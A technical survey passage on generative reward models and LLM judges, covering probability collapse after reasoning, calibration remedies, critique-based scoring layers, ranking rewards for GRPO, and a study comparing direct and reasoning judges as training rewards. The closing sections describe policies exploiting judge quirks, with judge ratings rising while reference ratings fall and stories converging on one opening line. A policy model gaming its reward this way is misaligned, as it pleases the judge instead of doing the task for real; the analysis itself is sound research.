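Ordinary next-token prediction is part of the cause, since a text that has argued that an answer is wrong rarely continues with "Yes". The usual training methods strengthen the effect. Suppose that rationales of a certain kind argue for accepting the answer and are right 70% of the time, and let p be the probability of "Yes" after such a rationale. If the training target were always the true label, the expected loss would be −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. But developers usually keep only the rationales that reached the right verdict. After this filter, "Yes" follows every accepting rationale in the training data, so the loss is lowest at p = 1.

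Reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which is highest at p = 1. A judge that always writes "Yes" is right 70% of the time, while one that writes it with probability 0.7 is right 58% of the time. A Kullback-Leibler penalty slows this drift, but the reward itself never favours an honest 0.7.

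An extreme probability can still be justified. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to report their confidence, treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of the chance that the model will solve the problem, and confidence after reasoning as an estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. Similarly, a judge's probability can reasonably move from 0.70 to 0.99 after the judge has properly redone a calculation.

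Suppose a direct GenRM gives 100 answers a score of 0.70 each, and 70 of them are correct. A reasoning judge that finds every error gives the correct answers 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.02. If the judge instead picks 70 answers at random to score 0.99 and gives the rest 0.02, about 49 of the 70 will be correct, so an answer scored 0.99 has only a 70% chance of being correct. The set of scores is the same in both cases, but the Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, is almost 0 for the judge that finds every error and 0.41 for the one that picks at random. The direct GenRM's Brier score is 0.21.

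Even an accurate probability does not measure quality. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues object that the probability reflects the model's confidence in its judgement, which need not match human preference. If two essays differ only in one spelling mistake, a pairwise judge can reasonably give the better one 0.99, although the difference in quality is tiny.

### Prompted judges with and without reasoning

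Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how reasoning changes the probabilities of four judges in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The judges were GPT-4o and three smaller open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B. Prometheus had already been trained as a judge, but Wang and colleagues only prompted the models, without training them further.

Each judge either gave its verdict immediately or first wrote a brief explanation. The study used three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 9 in a separate prompt. In pairwise scoring, it rated both answers in one prompt, and in pairwise ranking it named the better one. The test data were RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons and 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which the human judges were unanimous. A tie counted as half right.

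Wang and colleagues compared the most probable verdict (the mode) with the probability-weighted mean. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Each case is one combination of judge, format and prompt, tested on MT-Bench or on one of RewardBench's four groups. With the mean, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of the 40 cases that used ratings. The table gives overall RewardBench accuracy in percent, first with an explanation and then without one.

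| Judge | Pointwise scoring, mode | Pointwise scoring, mean | Pairwise scoring, mean | Pairwise ranking, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 84.0 | 87.4 → 88.0 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 88.6 → 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 → 72.2 | 72.7 → 79.3 | 72.1 → 76.8 | 74.2 → 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 → 62.7 | 63.8 → 72.1 | 68.1 → 71.0 | 63.9 → 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 → 66.0 | 64.6 → 75.2 | 70.5 → 70.8 | 69.7 → 48.8 |

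In pointwise scoring, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode. Most of the harm from explanations seems to come from narrower distributions, which make the mean less informative, because worse conclusions by the judges should have affected both methods about equally. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points, so the effect is mainly in small models.

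Wang and colleagues also measured the spread directly for GPT-4o and Llama. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings was about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale with an explanation and 0.8 without one. Llama's averages were 0.5 and 0.8, respectively. Explanations narrowed the distribution for both judges in every format and on both benchmarks.

The narrowing was most extreme when GPT-4o named the better answer. With the two labels counted as 0 and 1, its standard deviation was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. If every comparison had the same spread, the favoured label would have a probability of 0.996 without an explanation and 0.999996 with one. GPT-4o's probabilities were already extreme without an explanation, so reasoning is not the only cause of collapse.

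The mean does better mostly because it breaks ties. Without explanations, the most probable rating (the mode) was the same for both answers in 17% of RewardBench comparisons for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. In those ties, the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. When the modes differed, the mode and the mean were about equally accurate. On a scale from 1 to 99, the mode still tied in 20% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

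The exception is pairwise ranking by the three smaller models, where explanations helped every model, by between 5 and 21 points. Comparing two answers in one step is probably hard for a small model, so it gains more from working through the comparison than it loses from the narrower spread of its probabilities. Rating both answers seems to help in the same way, because Llama reached 76.8% in pairwise scoring without an explanation, higher than in ranking with one. Prometheus may also have fallen to 48.8% without an explanation because it was trained to write feedback before a verdict.

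The probabilities were also still useful after the model wrote an explanation. In one test, Llama wrote an explanation and then chose between the first answer, the second and a tie. Choosing a verdict for each order of the answers and then combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%.

The study used one prompt design per format and a single brief rationale each time, so its results for general models may not carry over to judges trained to reason for thousands of tokens.

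### Calibration after reasoning

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) defines a reward as calibrated when its scores match how often answers are correct. If the reward model scores many answers at 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct. The paper describes judges whose scores come from next-token probabilities as badly overconfident.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. It measured expected calibration error by sorting predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaging the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy. Reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in most settings, in one case from an error of 0.047 to 0.200. But it improved the calibration of agreement between sampled answers in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed the comparison. The best-calibrated measure was token probability in 13 of the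 16 without reasoning and agreement in 13 of the 16 with it. The variance formula would predict this if reasoning moves the uncertainty out of the final token.

Adjusting the probabilities afterwards only partly solves the problem. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 5.4 turns 0.99 into 0.70, which corrects the overconfidence in the earlier example. But if a convincing wrong answer and a correct one both had 0.99, both now have 0.70, so the probabilities still don't distinguish them.

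Another remedy is to have the model write its confidence as a number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't penalise guessing. Its method also rewards the stated confidence, using a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the best expected result for an honest estimate. Squared error is one example. If a verdict has a 70% chance of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected penalty is

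$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The reward for the verdict alone was highest at certainty.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models are better calibrated than other models when they state their confidence in words, and attributes this to how they adjust their confidence as they reason. Their token probabilities can still collapse, because a model can end its rationale with "I am about 70% sure" and then give "Yes" a probability near 1. The three studies tested models that answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning GenRMs.

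### A scoring layer after the critique

A reward model can keep both the reasoning and a graded score by replacing the verdict token with a scoring layer. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) adds this layer to a language model and keeps the model's output matrix. The model writes a critique of a single answer, and the scoring layer then computes a number from the question, the answer and the critique.

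Training has three steps. First, the model learns to imitate critiques by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model. The trained model then writes its own critiques of the same answers, which replace the originals. Finally, the developers add the scoring layer and train the whole model on the new critiques with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_c, c_c) - r(x, y_r, c_r)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

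where y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected answers, and c_c and c_r are the model's critiques of them. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second, with weight λ, preserves the model's ability to write critiques.

The second step addresses a cause of collapse. The scoring layer is trained on the model's own critiques, including mistaken ones, with the true preference as the target, so it can learn how much weight to give a critique. A judge trained on filtered rationales, by contrast, is never trained on persuasive arguments for the wrong verdict.

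Ankner and colleagues trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and compared them with discriminative models trained on the same preferences. The critiques raised average RewardBench accuracy by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 at 70B. In Best-of-N with 16 answers, they raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, by 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B.

Most of this gain depended on the second step. Training the scoring layer on the larger model's critiques lowered RewardBench accuracy by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. It also lowered the ArenaHard win rate by 3.31 and 1.56 points, more than the critiques had added.

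The comparison somewhat favours the critique models, because Llama 3.1 405B chose the preferred answers, wrote the original critiques and judged the ArenaHard contests. The discriminative models learned only from its choices, while the critique models also learned from its written reasons.

The version that Liu and colleagues built from Gemma 2 27B showed a much smaller benefit, averaging only 0.1 points more than their Bradley-Terry model across their four benchmarks. It scored 5.5 points higher on RMB but 4.3 points lower on PPE Correctness. Its pattern of scores falls between those of the Bradley-Terry model and DeepSeek-GRM.

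Writing several critiques and averaging their scores helps little. Ankner and colleagues tried up to 16 critiques and found gains only on RewardBench's reasoning questions, of at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. With the 8B model, only questions with answers of one or two sentences improved consistently, and accuracy on the others fell after eight critiques. The version by Liu and colleagues, whose score barely changes between critiques, gained only 0.3 points from averaging eight. This stability means one critique is nearly enough, but it may also mean that the scoring layer relies mostly on the answer, which is still in its input, and little on the critique.

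### A mean rating after the rationale

*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) keeps the verdict token but changes how the judge learns to use it. The judge writes a rationale and rates an answer from 1 to 5. The score is the mean of the five possible ratings, each weighted by the probability the judge gives it.

Cross-entropy is a poor loss for ratings because it ignores the distance between them. Suppose the correct rating is 1, and two judges each give it a probability of 0.5. One puts the other half on 2, and the other puts it on 5. Both have a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, but their mean ratings are 1.5 and 3, with squared errors of 0.25 and 4. TRACT therefore adds the squared error of the mean:

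$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\Big(\sum_k k\,p(k \mid x, v) - s^*\Big)^2 - \log p(v, s^* \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt with the answer to be rated, v is the rationale, and s* is the correct rating. The second term is the usual fine-tuning loss for the rationale and rating.

Training follows nearly the same sequence as in Critique-out-Loud. Chiang and colleagues first train a model on about 100,000 examples with rationales and ratings by GPT-4. The model then writes its own rationales and ratings for the same examples. They discard the model's ratings, pair its rationales with GPT-4's ratings, and train a new model from the starting weights.

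The second round is necessary because the first model learned to rely too heavily on the rationales it was given, which GPT-4 had written ratings to match. With GPT-4's rationales, the first model predicted the training ratings with a typical error of 0.12 points. With its own rationales, the error rose to 0.63. After the second round, the error was 0.45 with either the training rationales or the new model's own. The final model therefore fits its training data less closely but judges more accurately when it writes its own rationale.

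The table gives the average correlation with the reference ratings on four test sets, for judges built from Mistral 7B.

| Training | Score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratings, no rationale | Written rating | 0.488 |
| GPT-4's rationales | Written rating | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's ratings with squared error, no rationale | Mean rating | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's rationales with squared error | Mean rating | 0.556 |
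| Own rationales, cross-entropy only | Written rating | 0.521 |
| Own rationales, cross-entropy only | Mean rating | 0.617 |
| Own rationales with squared error (TRACT) | Mean rating | 0.650 |

The judge that gave a mean rating without reasoning did better than the one that reasoned and wrote a whole number. Reasoning still helped, but only by 0.027 over the best judge without rationales. The two cross-entropy rows for the judge's own rationales come from the same trained model, so the whole gain from 0.521 to 0.617 comes from taking the mean instead of the written rating. The judge evidently still spread its probability over more than one rating, presumably because it had learned from imperfect rationales paired with independent ratings.

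Averaging over more rationales hardly changed TRACT's results. It improved the judge that wrote whole numbers, but that judge still did worse with several rationales than TRACT did with one. *REAL* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning. It rewards rationales that lead to an accurate mean rating and also trains the final prediction directly. This direct training gives the rating's probabilities their own target, which a right-or-wrong reward does not provide.

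### Reasoning only when the first verdict is unsure

A third approach reads a probability before any reasoning has sharpened it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, train a judge to name the better of two answers in its first token. Its confidence is the absolute gap between the log-probabilities of the two labels:

$$c(x) = \left|\log p(A \mid x) - \log p(B \mid x)\right|$$

If the gap is at least 5, meaning the favoured label has a probability of at least about 0.993, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge writes a short reflection and a second verdict.

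A judge that has just written "A" as its verdict may go on to justify it without reconsidering. Zhu and colleagues therefore include each training comparison twice, once with "A" and once with "B" as a forced first verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge only for a correct final verdict, so in one of the two copies it must reverse the first verdict to earn the reward.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, use a similar design with two training stages and 20,000 comparisons. The first stage trains the immediate verdict with

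$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(p(z^*) - p(\bar{z})\big) - \lambda\log\big(p(A) + p(B)\big)$$

where z* is the correct label and z̄ the wrong one. The second term moves probability onto the two labels. The first resembles the Bradley-Terry loss, but the formula in the paper applies the sigmoid to a difference between probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

With this restriction, training that follows the formula makes the immediate verdict overconfident. If annotators would prefer A 70% of the time, the first term is lowest when the difference is 0.85, which means a probability of 0.92 for A. If they would prefer A more than 73% of the time, it is lowest when the judge gives A a probability of 1. This overconfidence matters less here than it would for a reward, because the probabilities are used only to identify which verdicts are relatively doubtful.

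In the second stage, the developers append the word "tie" to the prompt as a signal to reason. They train the judge with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted response. This stage changed the accuracy of the immediate verdicts by at most 0.7 points on any benchmark.

The trained judge reasons only if two measures of confidence are both low. One is the difference between p(A) and p(B), and the other falls when more probability goes to tokens other than the labels. Each measure counts as low if it is below its average for the training comparisons that the judge got right. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench is a set of hard problems on which one answer is objectively better.

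| Judge | First token only | Always reasoning | Reasoning when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, 14B | 76.8 | 82.9 | 81.1 |
| Fast-Slow, 4B | 76.9 | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 |

Unlike most of the prompted judges, these judges clearly benefit from reasoning, but they had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The 8B Fast-Slow judge used 22.5% fewer tokens on average than if it had always reasoned. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where few immediate verdicts were confident enough to skip reasoning. An immediate verdict took 0.12 seconds, and a reasoned one took about 27 seconds.

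The confidence measures were fairly reliable. The 8B judge settled 5,687 of 14,632 judgements with the first token, and about 96% of these were right. The other 214 were confident errors, which this method cannot catch.

In the same tests, reasoning corrected 1,803 wrong immediate verdicts but reversed 860 right ones. Wu and colleagues calculate that always choosing the better of the two modes would give 98.9% on RewardBench and 90.3% on JudgeBench, and conclude that better selection could bring large gains. These ceilings are probably too optimistic, because the reasoned verdicts involve random sampling and no selection rule could predict the disagreements that come from chance. Even if both verdicts were coin tosses, at least one would be right 75% of the time.

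A strong discriminative model can score about as well without writing anything. Skywork-Reward-V2, built on a Qwen3 model of the same size, averaged 83.2% at 8B, 1.1 points less than the Fast-Slow judge. At 4B, both averaged 81.4%. But Skywork was trained on about 20 million comparisons, a thousand times as many as the Fast-Slow judge.

### What each design gives up

Pairwise accuracy can't measure how well a judge preserves a graded score. It would stay the same if scores of 0.99 and 0.02 became 0.51 and 0.49. These benchmark results therefore understate how much the designs differ in the kind of score they produce.

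| Design | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Direct GenRM | A graded probability from one token | The chance to check an answer in writing |
| Reasoning GenRM with one rationale | Written checking | Most of the gradation |
| Reasoning GenRM with many rationales | Written checking and a graded mean | Speed and low cost |
| Critique-out-Loud | Written checking and a finely graded score | A score that can be read as a probability |
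| TRACT | Written checking and a graded rating | The use of comparisons as training data, since it needs ratings |
| CAMEL and Fast-Slow | Low cost on easy comparisons | A graded score on the comparisons that need reasoning |

The judge in the last row is awkward to use as a reward model because it gives a graded probability for clear cases, where the size of the score matters least, and a written verdict for close ones. A developer could combine the first-token probability with the later verdict, but given the 860 reversals, the later verdict shouldn't always get more weight.

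## Using the judgements as rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer the policy writes. A pointwise judge can supply p(Yes) directly, with one call per answer. A pairwise judge needs something to compare the answer with. Wang and colleagues, who introduced Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), describe the usual arrangement. The policy writes one extra answer by always choosing its most probable next token, and the reward for each sampled answer y is the probability that the judge prefers it to this reference answer:

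$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(A \mid x, y, y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

### Probabilities, log-odds and bare preferences

Probabilities are not always the best scale for a reward. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds recover the difference between the two answers' hidden scores:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = r_{\mathrm{BT}}(x, y) - r_{\mathrm{BT}}(x, y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reference answer's score is the same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The log-odds therefore give the same advantages as the Bradley-Terry scores would.

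The probabilities depend on how good the reference answer is. Suppose three answers have hidden scores of 2, 1 and 0. Against a reference with a score of 1, their probabilities are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, which are evenly spaced like the scores. Against a weak reference with a score of −2, they are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.88, and the gap between the best two answers is less than half the gap between the second and third. The log-odds are evenly spaced in both cases.

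Log-odds have no upper limit, however. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds only about 0.01 to it but doubles the log-odds from 4.6 to 9.2, so one overconfident judgement can dominate a group.

A judge can also write the reward as a number. Like the pointwise J1, the judge in *IRPM* (2026) learns from comparisons but scores answers one at a time. In training, the judge's own reward for each number depends on how that number compares with the numbers the judge gave the other answer in the pair.

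Online DPO can use the judge's written "A" or "B" without a numerical score. The policy writes two answers to a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the DPO loss makes that answer more probable relative to the other. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. A narrow preference counts as much as a clear one, because the letter doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is.

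### What collapse does to the advantages

Wang and colleagues trained a pointwise reasoning judge whose probabilities collapsed toward 0 and 1, with 42.3% below 0.1 and 46.0% above 0.9. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes from such scores in a group of four answers, and the advantages it computes if each answer's reward is instead the number of other answers in the group that it beats.

| p | Advantage from p | Advantage from log-odds | Wins | Advantage from wins |
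|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 0.02 | −1.73 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

With probabilities as rewards, the policy learns to avoid the fourth answer but learns almost nothing about which of the other three is best. The log-odds separate the third answer from the first two a little more but still can't distinguish the first two from each other, while the win counts separate all four.

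Standardising magnifies tiny differences when every answer in a group gets nearly the same probability. Scores of 0.991, 0.990, 0.990 and 0.989 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, although the differences may be just noise. Win counts don't solve this, because a judge that must pick a winner will rank even equally good answers.

### Rewards from rankings

Wang and colleagues trained a discriminative and a generative reward model on the same human comparisons. The generative model, which also learned from the annotators' written explanations, was clearly better at ranking answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but it lost most of this advantage when used as a reward. They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval2, where a language model compares a policy's answers to 805 user requests with those of an older GPT-4 model. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained on the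 generative model's probabilities won 31.4% of comparisons, and the one trained on discriminative scores won 30.5%.

RRC uses only the judge's choices. In its round-robin form, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins:

$$r(x, y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{I}(y_i \succ y_j)$$

GRPO would cancel the constant α if wins were the only reward. But when the policy reasons before answering, it also gets a reward of 1 for following the required format, so α sets the weight of the ranking relative to the format reward. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.1. Results changed little for values between 0.05 and 0.5 and worsened above 1.

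RRC can also take a majority vote over several judgements of each pair, but the majorities may form a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each answer has one win, so the policy would learn nothing from them. RRC repairs the cycle by accepting the most lopsided results first. It places A above B and B above C, then discards the 5–3 result because it conflicts with that order. The order A, B, C contradicts 8 of the 24 votes, fewer than any other order. With eight votes per pair, this repair raised the AlpacaEval2 score by 0.6 points for a 3B judge and 1.9 for an 8B judge.

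In a round robin with consistent verdicts, eight answers always get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether the best is far ahead or only slightly better. These counts therefore reflect the order of the answers but not how much better one is than another, although Wang and colleagues argue that win counts reflect both.

The argument works better for RRC's other form, which compares each answer with a fixed set of anchor answers. If one answer beats seven of the eight anchors and another beats two, five anchors lie between them in quality, whereas two similar answers will beat about the same number. A reference model writes the anchors before training, so the standard stays the same as the policy improves. But once the policy's answers beat every anchor, they all get the same reward.

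The table shows results for a Llama 3.1 8B policy that reasons before answering and was trained with 8B reward models. WildBench contains difficult requests from real users, MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of part of MMLU, and MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
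| Discriminative score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating the reference, with reasoning | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| The same probability, without reasoning | 35.1 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Round-robin wins | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The improvement on AlpacaEval2 from 35.8% to 41.3% comes partly from using eight votes per comparison. Ranking with single verdicts reached 39.4%, which is 3.6 of the 5.5 points. On MMLU-Redux, most of the apparent gain comes from avoiding the drop caused by training on probabilities, which had lowered the score from 55.4% to 51.4%.

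Wang and colleagues also gave the probability-based reward as many judge calls as RRC used, this time with 3B judges. It still scored lower, so extra computation doesn't explain the gains. On AlpacaEval2, it reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for round-robin wins and 35.8% for anchors. This is surprising, since averaging over rationales should restore a graded score. The likely reason is that repeated comparisons with one reference answer can't separate two answers that both beat it easily. RRC compares each answer with several others of varying quality.

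### Counting the judge's calls

Wang and colleagues present anchors as the form of RRC that takes less compute, but in their experiments anchors needed more judge calls. A round robin among m answers takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, which grows as m², although the paper says m log m. Comparing m answers with n anchors takes mn calls, which is fewer only if n is below (m − 1)/2. With eight answers, anchors therefore save calls only if there are three or fewer, and the main experiments used eight anchors.

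| Reward for a group of eight answers | Calls with one vote | Calls with eight votes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating one reference | 8 | 64 |
| Round robin | 28 | 224 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 512 |

Training reportedly took 10.5 hours with the probability reward, 13.2 with the round robin and 10.6 with anchors, a different order from the number of calls. The judges ran in parallel with the policy's training, so the number of calls evidently didn't determine the time. With larger groups, anchors need fewer calls than a round robin. For 32 answers, eight anchors take 256 calls, about half as many.

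A knockout tournament, like the one RRM used in Best-of-N, also saves comparisons. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) uses one to train a model to write research reports with web searches. Eight reports need four comparisons in the first round, two in the second and one in the final. A report earns a point for each win, so the winner gets 3, the runner-up 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four 0. An unlucky draw can knock out a good report early, so the tournament can be repeated with new pairings and the points added up.

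The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, prompted with a rubric for each question. The table compares the rewards after one and two passes through the training data. The hours are for the first pass.

| Reward | Judge calls per question | Hours | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores (mean of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
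| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that tournaments give better results than comparing all pairs, with less computation. The evidence for better results is weak. Three tournaments did best after one pass and worst after two, which suggests that single training runs vary by several points. The ten tournament designs tested average 51.8 after two passes, about one point above all pairs. The best pointwise method scored 50.7, so comparisons did not clearly beat pointwise scores either. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge during training and also graded the final reports, so the scores partly measure how well the policy had learned to write reports that this judge rates highly.

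The same idea has spread to images. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes Pref-GRPO, which rewards each generated image with its win rate against the others in its group.

### Spreading a verdict over the answer

All of these methods give one reward to the whole answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, use the judge's token probabilities to divide the reward among the answer's tokens. The judge reads the answer and a criterion and writes "True" or "False". If e_t is the list of numbers that represents token t inside the judge, and z is the verdict, the token's contribution is estimated as

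$$b_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} \log p(z \mid x, y, \text{criterion})$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the judge's verdict is to small changes in a token's representation. A softmax turns the tokens' contributions to the verdict into shares that sum to 1, and each token gets its share of the reward. This takes one backward pass through the judge and no extra training.

The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.9 with this method and 65.9 with ordinary GRPO. But as a side effect, the last words of even a very good answer usually get a negative advantage. The method credits each token with the sum of the rewards from its position to the end of the answer. This sum tends to fall toward zero as the answer proceeds, and GRPO then subtracts one average taken over all positions.

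### Accurate judges and useful rewards

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested judges as sources of reward in creative writing and found that the more accurate ones usually trained the worse policies.

The experiment starts from the Reddit stories and votes in LitBench. A direct GenRM with 32 billion parameters, built on Qwen3, learned to predict which of two stories had more votes and reached 79% accuracy on held-out pairs. This model, the Gold judge, then stood in for human readers and labelled about 21,800 further pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each size had a direct version, trained by supervised fine-tuning on the verdict, and a reasoning version, trained with GRPO.

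On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the Gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every model size. This is the opposite of the LitBench result, and reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference. The 4B model agreed with the Gold judge on 60.0% of pairs before training, 64.7% after imitating rationales written by Qwen3-32B, and 83.2% after GRPO.

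The reasoning judges' training included a bonus that had no effect. A correct judgement earned 1 point, or 2 if the judge's majority verdict was right in both orders of the stories. But either all the correct judgements in a group got the bonus or none did. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories, and the judge compared them in both orders. If its two verdicts cancelled out, the trainer discarded the pair. Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the Gold judge compared stories from different stages and different runs. These comparisons produce Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning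 about 64% of the time.

The table gives the direct judge's lead, which is the difference between the highest ratings the two policies reached. The last column converts this lead into a win rate.

| Policy | Judge | Lead in Elo (95% interval) | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
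| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

Training with the direct judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those seven the interval excludes zero. The intervals reflect only the limited number of comparisons between stories. Each setting has only one run per judge, so the intervals don't show how much the results would change if the policies were trained again.

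Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their highest rating by the end of training, losing 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while its Gold rating fell from 803 to 501. At step 460, a policy whose judge was the same model without any training as a judge had a Gold rating of 542.

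A judge can also become more accurate during training but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and trained a policy with each version. The version from step 250 agreed with the Gold judge on 79.2% of pairs and the final version agreed on 82.3%, but the earlier version trained a better policy. Both versions have the same format and training objective, so this result avoids the main objection to comparing direct and reasoning judges, though it comes from only one judge.

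### Why accuracy can mislead

In online DPO, it matters which pairs a judge gets wrong as well as how many. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the better story relative to the worse one. If the judge labels the pair wrongly, the gradient of the loss changes by β∇Δ, which differs from pair to pair.

Suppose one judge makes random errors on 20% of pairs. At the start of training, these errors shrink the average update to 60% of its proper size but don't change its direction. Another judge is wrong on only 15% of pairs, but always because it favors stories with a dramatic first line. Training with this judge steadily pushes the policy toward writing such lines. They may be rare in the human stories used to measure the judge's accuracy but common in the policy's stories after a few hundred steps, in which case the judge's error rate on the policy's stories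 rises during training.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that reasoning judges may be more prone to this because GRPO rewards only the verdict. A judge could learn arguments that lead to the right label on human stories but not on those written by the policy. They did not test this explanation.

Direct judges did not prevent the policy from becoming repetitive either. With a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage began with the same line. The Gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across the whole set.

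### Limits of the comparison

The experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the direct judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. A direct judge trained with GRPO might have shown the same weakness.

A more serious problem is that the Gold judge, used as the reference, is itself a direct GenRM, built on the same family of models and trained in the same way as the direct judges. The direct judges may share its quirks on unfamiliar stories, and the policies trained with them would then get high ratings for reasons unrelated to good writing. The Gold judge's 79% accuracy was measured on human stories, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge evaluates the policies' stories, which no people rated.

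Raychev and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best stages of policies trained by direct and reasoning judges. The direct judge's policy won 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%), including 17 of 40 with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. They call the result inconclusive, and it does leave open which policy is better. But the Gold ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82% in these two settings, well above the 43% and 63% from Qwen3-235B's comparisons. The direct judges' lead is therefore probably much smaller than the Gold ratings suggest, and it may not exist.

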